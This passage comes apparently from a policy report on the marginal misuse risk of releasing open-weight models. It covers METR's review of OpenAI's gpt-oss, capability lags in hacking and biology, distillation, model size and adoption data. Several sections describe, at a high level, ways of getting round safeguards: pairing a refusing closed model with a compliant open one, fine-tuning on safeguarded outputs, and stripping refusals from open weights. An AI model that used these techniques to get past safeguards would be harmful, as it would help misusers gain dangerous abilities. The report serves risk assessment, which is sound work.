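
### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method before the release. One was METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published an account of its review in October 2025. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR counted eight. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented.

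Following the recommendations, OpenAI corrected the ProtocolQA test, which had overestimated how well models did, and tested all the models again. It also added training data closer to that test. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests but not on that one, so a model's rating as High or below High could depend on ProtocolQA.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for rating a model as High, and METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High.

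METR kept its review narrow at OpenAI's request, and its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. It didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also didn't consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate purposes and then publishes the result. The review concerned whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the High level, and none of the six urgent recommendations dealt with the comparison with other open models, so it provides little evidence about marginal risk. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to earlier drafts, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

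### How far open models trailed in 2026

By 2026, government institutes were running their own tests of the leading open models and measuring the gap with closed models in months. A four-month gap means an open model performs about as well as the best closed model released four months earlier.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks covering specific skills, at levels from technical non-expert to seasoned specialist, and on simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

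| Tester | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Performs about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
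| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

For both models, the lag was longer on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a security company that ran the model on its own servers, also found it strongest on self-contained technical tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, takes UK AISI's result as a sign that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. UK AISI is more cautious because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to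 get the best out of them.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, when the model was available online but Moonshot had not yet published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The scores are reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. On the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2's 24.4% is three points above its score in CAISI's assessment earlier in July, so differences of a few points between separate test runs deserve little weight.

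K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on these. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as a US official has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would teach general skills but few offensive ones. The allegation is disputed and the explanation is speculative, but any developer that trains a model on a closed model's public answers could end up with a similar gap between general and offensive skills.

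Biology has fewer recent results. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on both hacking and biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

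Estimates of the lag across all abilities are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts it at six months to a year, according to Zhang. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on external data.

The hacking measurements from July were soon out of date. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which also requires models to exploit flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro's published score of 74.7 is close to the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in July. However, the two figures come from different test runs, and closed models have improved since July. If the figures are roughly comparable,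 the best open-weight score more than doubled between late July and early November.

### What a lag in months means for one release

A lag measures time, and the same number of months can correspond to a small or a large difference in ability. CAISI's method makes this easy to calculate. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

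and it presents capability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Suppose the best closed models gain 400 points a year. An open model that trails by four months is then about 133 points behind, and on a task that it solves half the time, the best closed model succeeds 68% of the time. If closed models gain 1,200 points a year, the same four months amount to 400 points, and the closed model succeeds 91% of the time. (These rates are invented.)

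CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking ability, but its ExploitBench score was 37% of Mythos Preview's. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. It adds that its lag estimate can't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

Open releases can also add a lot of capability without narrowing the lag behind closed models. If both improve at the same pace, the lag stays the same, but each leading open release gives people a more capable model to download. Kimi K3 fitted the existing pattern of a four-to-seven-month lag, according to The Decoder, and it still raised the average open-weight result on "The Last Ones" from 11 steps to 17.

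The marginal risk of a release depends on how the model compares with other open models, and on how soon another developer would have published one as good. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3, which did better in the joint hacking tests, on 27 July. If Z.ai had withheld its model and Moonshot had gone ahead anyway, people would have had an open model with at least GLM-5.2's hacking ability about six weeks later, a shorter delay than the four-to-seven-month lag behind closed models. This comparison is rough because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 about 750 billion, so some people who can run GLM-5.2 can't run K3.

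UK AISI uses the lag between closed and open models to estimate how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A developer can't infer from a four-month lag that its release gives misusers nothing new. More capable closed models may refuse to help misusers, as Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's test, so a weaker model that complies can be more useful to them.

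A lag measured in one field also can't be used to estimate the lag in another. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. In biology, the most detailed comparison of open models in this report is still OpenAI's from August 2025, and all three open-weight models it used are more than a year old.

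## What a later model adds as a starting point for others

A new model may get the same scores as an older open-weight model on general benchmarks and still be smaller, better at long tasks or easier to train further, so it may be more useful to people who build on it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest a model after any material change in its training data, architecture, tool use or mode of release, instead of relying on an earlier safety assessment.

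Such improvements matter most when they let people do harm they couldn't have done with the older model, and less when they only save time or money for people who already could. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use an open-weight model into four tiers, which help distinguish these cases.

| Tier | What they can do with published weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software, and use jailbreaks and bypass tools that somebody else made |
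| Skilled developers | Fine-tune and edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune it fully, build agents around it and optimise the whole system |
| Well-resourced actors | Work on it much as its developer could, with comparable expertise, data, money and computing power |

An improvement changes who can do harm if it gives less skilled users a dangerous ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and names highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. But an improvement that only a professional team can exploit at first may later reach ordinary users through derivative models.

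### The same ability in a smaller model

A graphics card runs a model quickly only if the weights fit into its memory. The weights need roughly

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of how language models reason, used a gaming graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Four open-weight models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters fitted on the card. A model with 32 billion parameters needed about 21 gigabytes even when quantised to just over five bits per parameter, so the computer had to split the work between the card and the main processor. This made long reasoning very slow but didn't change the answers.

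In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the models that fit on one top gaming card, then priced at under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The small models matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in December 2024, and LG AI Research's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

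According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by about three months on average in October 2025. Together, the two findings suggest that models able to run on a gaming card match the best open model some three to nine months later. This estimate is rough because Epoch measured the two lags in different ways. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months.

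AI Engineer (2026) reports a slower forecast for the models of 2026. In a talk, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a single 32-gigabyte gaming card in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out, and he called this conservative. Phones take longer still. The investor Tunguz claims that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running on a phone, matches GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release, but his comparison of model sizes rests on one coding benchmark.

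People without a suitable GPU can rent access, which is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year.

A smaller model of equal ability can change who is able to do harm, because ordinary users and skilled developers can run it on their own hardware without a hosting company. For a professional team with its own servers, it mainly lowers costs. Its release may make only a brief difference, since Epoch's figures suggest that another developer would probably have published a similar small model within months.

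### Reasoning traces that smaller models can learn from

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It works better when the outputs include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer, because the small model can learn the method as well as the result. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can hide the traces and close accounts that collect too many answers, but anyone who has the weights can generate as many traces as their hardware allows.

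DeepSeek's R1, a large open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, is the best-known example. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen models, and published them too. Epoch's data include scores on GPQA Diamond, the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and the general index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
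|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B trained on the updated R1's outputs | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61 | 74 | 42 |

Training on R1's outputs coincided with a 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond at the same size. Four months later, a model with a quarter of the parameters did about as well on all three measures. With the same quantisation as in *Free Energy Heuristics*, the smaller model would take up a little over 5 gigabytes and easily fit on the 12-gigabyte card that was too small for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its teacher and starting model were both newer, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

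These are general scores, and a small model may learn few dangerous skills from a teacher that refuses to demonstrate them, as The Decoder suggested of Kimi K3. When the teacher's weights are public, its refusals are less of an obstacle because users can remove them.

Distillation takes a skilled developer or a professional team, but ordinary users can run the resulting model, so a better teacher model can enable more people to do harm. A new model adds to this risk only if it is a better teacher than the open models already available. In January 2025, few open models could match R1 as a teacher. A developer in late 2026 can choose among several strong open models, so another of equal quality matters less.

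Small models would improve even without distillation. Epoch AI estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the rate may be much higher for developers catching up with an existing capability. A commenter argues that training compute is no longer a good measure of the cost, because reasoning models also use a lot of compute when they run.

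### Base models and further training

A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet trained further to act as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Some developers publish it beside the finished model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A base model therefore contains most of the finished model's knowledge, without the later training to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

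There seems to be no published measurement of how much a base model adds to misuse when the finished model is also public. The effect is probably small for most misusers, because they can easily remove the finished model's refusals and don't need the base version to get a compliant model. The base model would be more useful to a professional team that wants to train a quite different kind of model, but mostly as a convenience, since the team could also retrain the finished model.

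A later model may also respond better to further training, so that a developer needs fewer examples or less computing power to teach it a new skill. *OSReward* (2026) tests models that judge whether an AI agent has done its job on a computer, which developers can use as rewards when they train agents. OS-Shepherd-9B, a specially trained model with 9 billion parameters, matched the average of the closed models and beat every general open-weight judge in the comparison, including much larger ones. The task is narrow and harmless, but the result shows that a small model can gain a lot from specialised training. We can't tell from this comparison whether an older model of the same size would have learned as much.

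A later model that learns more readily from further training mainly helps skilled developers who can afford a small training run but not a large one. If an older model needs 100 graphics cards to learn a dangerous skill and the new one needs a single machine, more people could use the new one to do harm. If both need only a single machine, the new one saves a few days. General benchmarks don't measure this difference, so a developer would have to train both models on the same data to find it.

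### Long tasks and tools

General benchmarks mostly ask short questions. In a long task, a model has to make a plan, use tools such as a browser or a command line, read the results and correct its mistakes. Small differences in reliability add up. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently and with no chance to recover, it completes the task with probability

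qⁿ

If a model has probability q of getting each step right, its chance of getting all 32 steps of a task right is about 73% when q is 0.99 and about 19% when q is 0.95. Models can often recover from an error, so this calculation exaggerates the difference. Still, it may help to explain why GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about equally well in science but differed so much on a simulated network attack. A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can help with long tasks by keeping more of the plan and the earlier results available.

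*NIBench* (2026) measured how much models depend on their instructions. It gave 19 models the same agent software and 56 brain-imaging tasks, first with the steps of the analysis written out and then without them. It scored correctness from 0 to 1.

| Models | Steps given | Steps not given | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 closed models | 0.935 to 0.994 | 0.810 to 0.949 | 0.09 |
| 8 open-weight models | 0.497 to 0.845 | 0.125 to 0.658 | 0.38 |

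The open-weight models varied widely, with losses from 0.09 to 0.51. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 did best when given the steps, and the 27-billion-parameter version did best without them. The smaller version should fit on a single 32-gigabyte gaming card. The researchers ran all eight models on their own machines, so the results may not hold for the largest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

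Experts can write out the steps, but novices usually can't. A model that does well without detailed instructions therefore helps novices more, and it may change who can do harm even if an older model does equally well when an expert guides it. The tasks in *NIBench* are harmless, so the size of this effect in a dangerous field is unknown.

A model's ability to use tools also matters, as browsing did for gpt-oss in biology. If a model can already use a browser well, ordinary users get some of the benefit that would otherwise require a professional team's work.

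### New input types

A model that accepts images, audio or video can help with problems that its user can't put into words. For example, someone too inexperienced to describe a failed experiment in text could photograph it and ask what went wrong.

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) compares open-weight and closed models on images and video. The best open model led at locating objects in an image, 86.97 points to 81.57, and narrowly led at finding an object from a description, 77.16 to 75.78. Closed models led by 11.3 points at following one object through a video, about twice their usual margin, and they lost the least accuracy as the videos got longer.

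If a new open-weight model closed that gap, it could match its rivals' text scores and still give people a better way to follow a person through camera footage. This would mostly help people who can't set up dedicated tracking software. For those who already use it, the model would be a convenience, so a fair baseline has to include existing tools as well as other language models.

### Models used in combination

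Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested splitting a harmful task between a capable closed model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker open one that mostly complies. On a test of writing deliberately flawed software, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

The success rate depended heavily on the quality of the open model. With the same closed partner, Llama 2 13B succeeded 4% of the time and the larger Llama 2 70B 43%. The partner helped less when the open model could already do some of the work. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with the partner. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because one language model wrote the test problems and another graded the answers.

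Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the uplift from a stronger model as

Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the stronger model's help and r_weak is the share that a weak, compliant model completes alone. They found large gains on questions that a small open model could hardly answer, and gains with other open models too. However, as open models improve, r_weak rises and there is less left to gain. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which several strong models agreed, and used that shared answer as the correct one. One of these models was DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Somebody running DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have answered the questions without any closed model.

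Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that further training an open model with help from a stronger closed model narrowed the performance gap between them by about 40% in one hazardous field, and that better closed models helped more. An open model's worst-case capability can therefore keep rising after release as closed models improve, even though the released weights stay the same, and a test at release can miss this.

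In these studies, the closed model is more capable, and the open one complies with requests that the closed one refuses. Two open-weight models whose refusals users have removed both comply, so combining them adds little unless the second has different skills or is better than the first. The objection from complementarity is therefore weaker when the two models are alike.

Open models can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such weaknesses are harder to find with the closed model alone, because its provider controls and monitors access. A later open model may be more useful if it resembles current closed models more closely, but mainly to people with the skill to look for weaknesses.

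### Models that few people can run

A very large model may add little for ordinary misusers, even if it is clearly better than anything they can run. The table estimates how many 32-gigabyte gaming cards it would take to hold the weights of each of four models. The figures for the Qwen models and GLM-5.2 assume the quantisation used in *Free Energy Heuristics*, and the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro uses its published size after heavy quantisation.

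| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 32-gigabyte cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B trained on R1's outputs | 8 billion | about 5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | 33 billion | about 21 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion | about 490 GB | 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 1,400 GB | 44 |

At $2,500 each, 44 cards would cost $110,000, plus the computers to hold them. A professional team could buy or rent this hardware, but few ordinary users could, and running a model of this size from slower memory would be impractical for most work. The main gain therefore goes to well-resourced actors, who may already have access to a comparable model or be able to train one.

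Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models than in smaller ones. A professional team able to run a large model therefore gains more by removing its safeguards, and the model's behaviour as released is a weaker guide to what the team could do with it.

Ordinary users may still benefit indirectly when someone distils the large model into a small one. If an equally good model to distil from is already public, withholding the new one probably wouldn't delay the small model by much. The delay would be longer if distilling the new model could pass on an ability that the older ones could not, such as finishing long tasks without detailed instructions. A developer can check this before release by training copies of the same small model on each large model's outputs and comparing the results, including in dangerous domains.

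## What adoption and software support add

Two equally capable open-weight models can differ enormously in how many people use them. Someone who downloads a model's weights also needs a program to run the model, enough hardware or a hosting company, and some instructions. Some models come with far more of this support than others, so a later release can add risk by being easier to use, even if it is no more capable.

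### What surrounds the weights

To run a model, a user needs an inference engine, a program that loads the weights and carries out the model's calculations. Each engine supports only certain model designs, so few people can use a model with an unusual design until programmers add support for it.

Most people also need a compressed version that fits their computer. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, published its 299-billion-parameter model Hy3 on 2 July 2026, and official compressed versions followed within eleven days, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Often, though, other people make the compressed versions. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied five years of Hugging Face downloads and found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old.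 The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen (4.6%) combined.

Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. Someone who downloads a repackaged model may therefore unintentionally get one that refuses fewer requests.

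Hosting companies spare users the cost of hardware. Licences affect these companies more than they affect criminals, because the companies have a business to lose. Moonshot's demand that large hosts sign a separate agreement could reduce the number of companies that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) credits the wide adoption of Meta's Llama 3 to its permissive licence and range of sizes. Honest developers who choose a model for its licence make derivatives and write guides, which misusers can also use.

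For long tasks, a model also needs a harness, software that gives it tools such as a command line and manages its work over many steps. In Semgrep's test of how well models find software flaws, the harness made a bigger difference than the choice between GLM-5.2 and the better Claude set-up.

Documentation and tutorials help people who would otherwise give up at the first error. The developer's name also matters, because people have more reason to write software and guides for a model that many others will want. According to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, Alibaba and Z.ai started building engineering systems around their published weights in 2025.

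### The first months of gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Lambert and Brand counted Hugging Face downloads of it and other large models at fixed intervals after release.

| Model | Developer | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million |
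| MiniMax M2.1 | MiniMax | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 |
| GLM 4.7 | Z.ai | 39,000 | 144,000 | 685,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 |

gpt-oss-120b had 788,000 downloads after two weeks. From then until day 180, when the total reached 21.5 million, it gained a steady 120,000 to 130,000 a day. By 23 May 2026 it had 37.8 million. This is unusual. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

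After 90 days, gpt-oss-120b had about 28 times as many downloads as MiniMax M2.1, which has nearly twice as many parameters. Lambert and Brand take gpt-oss-120b's success as a sign that American models remain popular long after release. But the developer's name can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-5 had about twelve times as many downloads as GLM 4.7 from the same company. The models also differ in quality, size, licence and software support, and the download counts don't separate these causes.

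A compressed version can account for most of a model's downloads. Lambert and Brand add up downloads across all of a model's official formats, and by 23 May the 8-bit version of GLM-5 had 7.9 million downloads, most of the model's total.

A model can gain many downloads after a slow start. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, but Lambert and Brand's list for 23 May gives it 16 million. The figures don't show whether people discovered it late or automated software started requesting it.

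### Downloads and derivatives by developer and country

Qwen is the most widely downloaded family of open language models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to that point, though Alibaba may have used different counting rules.

Qwen also leads in derivatives. In an August report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which gives Meta about 58,000. Developers were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 for Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

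Estimates by country vary even more.

| Source | What it counts | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Models less than a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder, on the same study | Popular new models | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads over the year to March 2026 | 41% | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

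The figures in the second row come from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, and the percentages in the last row follow from Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models and 723 million for American ones. China leads on every count, by between one and 21 percentage points. Repackaging probably explains some of the variation, because Longpre and colleagues' ranking lists many downloads under the volunteers who repackaged a model, wherever the original came from.

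These shares describe where developers have their headquarters, not where users are. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads by region, according to a reply on the newsletter Interconnects, so a large Chinese share is not evidence of which countries' criminals use open models.

### What a download count leaves out

Hugging Face counts each request for one of a few designated files as a download. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the file may be a small configuration file, and that the count includes requests that only check a file's details. One person or program can make many such requests. For example, the inference engine vLLM automatically fetches OPT-125M, an old, small model, as part of its software tests. Longpre and colleagues reduce this problem by counting one download per user per day.

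Some uses of a model hardly appear in Hugging Face's download counts. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds only one download, and people also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January 2026 it accounted for 27.2% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Its Hugging Face downloads showed no comparable rise.

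Also, most downloads are of models too small to matter much for the most serious harms. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. National totals therefore mostly count downloads of small models. A developer deciding whether to publish a large model would learn more from a comparison within one size class, such as the table for gpt-oss-120b and its rivals.

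### Support, awareness and switching

The argument that releasing a new model adds no risk depends on people knowing about the existing open model and being able to switch to it easily. Software support affects both. If the older model is obscure and nobody has compressed it, both conditions can fail, and a well-supported new model could then widen access.

Qwen has well over 100,000 derivatives, many guides and wide software support, whereas a new model from an unknown developer has none of these on its first day. Many derivatives are adapters, small add-ons that work only with the weights they were trained for. For an unskilled misuser, an older model that somebody has already modified may be more useful than a slightly better new one. An obscure release can therefore add little risk even if it is the more capable model.

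People who use hosted models can switch quickly. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only each month's ten most-used open models, so Meta's models may still have had some users, and Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. This is evidence for the premise that switching is easy, at least for people who already use AI models in their work.

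Software written for one model can also help people use others. In a security test described by Help Net Security, researchers at ProjectDiscovery ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct inside Codex CLI, a coding tool made by OpenAI. If new software also works with older models, it widens access whether or not the developer publishes new weights. Publishing them widens access further mainly when people would not otherwise have written the software or paid attention to open models.

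### Lambert's argument about weights and tooling

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, argues that weights alone don't reproduce what a leading model can do. He was responding to warnings about an open-weight equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had just announced, in April 2026, and opened to only a few partners because of its hacking abilities. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he lists three things that it takes to build and deploy such a model:

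1. the trained weights
2. a harness with tools that the model knows how to use
3. the software and computing power to run it

Lambert guesses that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters. Serving a model of that size would take around 100 NVIDIA H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and he thinks it might still be slow. Far fewer people can afford this than can download the weights. He expects such a model to strengthen the best attackers, but says it "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

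Lambert asks readers not to treat these estimates as ground truth, and he is unsure how much specialist knowledge went into Mythos. He thinks a model could learn most of its hacking skill from public code, which would help open models keep up in this field. He concedes that above some level of hacking ability, releasing the weights could become "morally grey". He has a stake in the debate because he runs the ATOM Project, which promotes investment in open models.

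Open models have since become larger and better at hacking. Lambert put the largest open models of the time at about 1 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, published seven months later, has 2.8 trillion. Its reported ExploitBench score is close to the July average of the leading American models. If those scores are comparable, this level of skill takes about a third of the parameters that Lambert guessed for Mythos. After heavy quantisation, the weights of K3.1 Pro would fit on about 18 H100 chips. At Lambert's rate of roughly $100 per chip per day, the chips would cost about $1,800 a day, which is too much for most teenagers but affordable for an organised criminal group. Renting the model from a host costs much less, but the host can watch for misuse.

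Lambert's argument can support either side, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 400 would-be misusers can run an older open-weight model, but only 5% of them can build a good harness for it.

| Case | Can run the model | Share with a good harness | Fully equipped misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, weights only | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| New model of equal ability, released with a harness | 400 | 50% | 200 |

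As Lambert points out, counting all 400 people who can run the older model would overstate its risk, since only 20 can use it to its full effect. But on that count, the new release adds 180 fully equipped misusers, although its weights are no better. A developer who says that bare weights do little harm therefore can't also assume that the older model's bare weights already gave misusers everything they need. If the new harness also works with the older model, the extra risk comes from publishing the harness, and withholding the new weights would not prevent it.

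The protection Lambert describes can also wear off, because anyone can write a harness once the weights are public, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. A developer who publishes only weights delays some misuse but can't control for how long.

### Evidence linking adoption to misuse

The clearest evidence comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues found that after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, in 2022, models of its type grew from under 1% to 20% of Hugging Face downloads within a year. Thousands of volunteers made adapters and fine-tuned versions. Most of this work was unrelated to abuse, but it made the models easier for everyone to customise.

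This doesn't show that popularity caused the abuse. Offenders may have chosen these models because they were the best that would run on a home computer, or because they could remove the safeguards. A link is still plausible, because unskilled offenders depend on software and adapted models that other people made.

For text models, the evidence is mostly about which models are available. Besides the thousands of models with their safeguards removed, Casper and colleagues cite some trained specifically for malicious tasks. These numbers don't measure how many people use the models or how much harm they do. Casper and colleagues add that the spread and use of open-weight models are hard to track because nobody runs them centrally.

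Download counts don't show whether better-supported models cause more harm, because they don't record how people use the models. To find out, researchers would need incident reports that name the model involved and an estimate of how many people use each model. They could then compare the rate of misuse per user for two equally capable models, one popular and one obscure.

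## How small increases in risk accumulate when the baseline moves

A developer can correctly conclude that a new open-weight model adds little risk, even as total risk rises with each release. This happens when each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging later ones. The baseline doesn't go back down, because nobody can take back weights once people have copied them.

### Fixed and moving baselines

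Chen and Alaga (2025) separate two kinds of baseline in their ICML workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also listed as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and it stays fixed however many models come out. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves up whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous one. The name "pre-AI" is loose because LLaMA 1 was already circulating in 2023, so a developer who uses such a baseline has to list what it contains.

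The choice of baseline can change a result a great deal. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. Suppose such a study has three groups with these invented results.

| Group | Share who complete the task |
|---|---|
| Internet access, no AI | 10% |
| Best open model so far | 20% |
| New model | 21% |

The new model adds 11 percentage points over the fixed baseline and one point over the moving baseline. The 11-point figure measures how much AI models have added altogether, and the one-point figure measures what this release adds for someone who already has the best open model. If the developer publishes only the smaller figure, readers can't work out the larger one.

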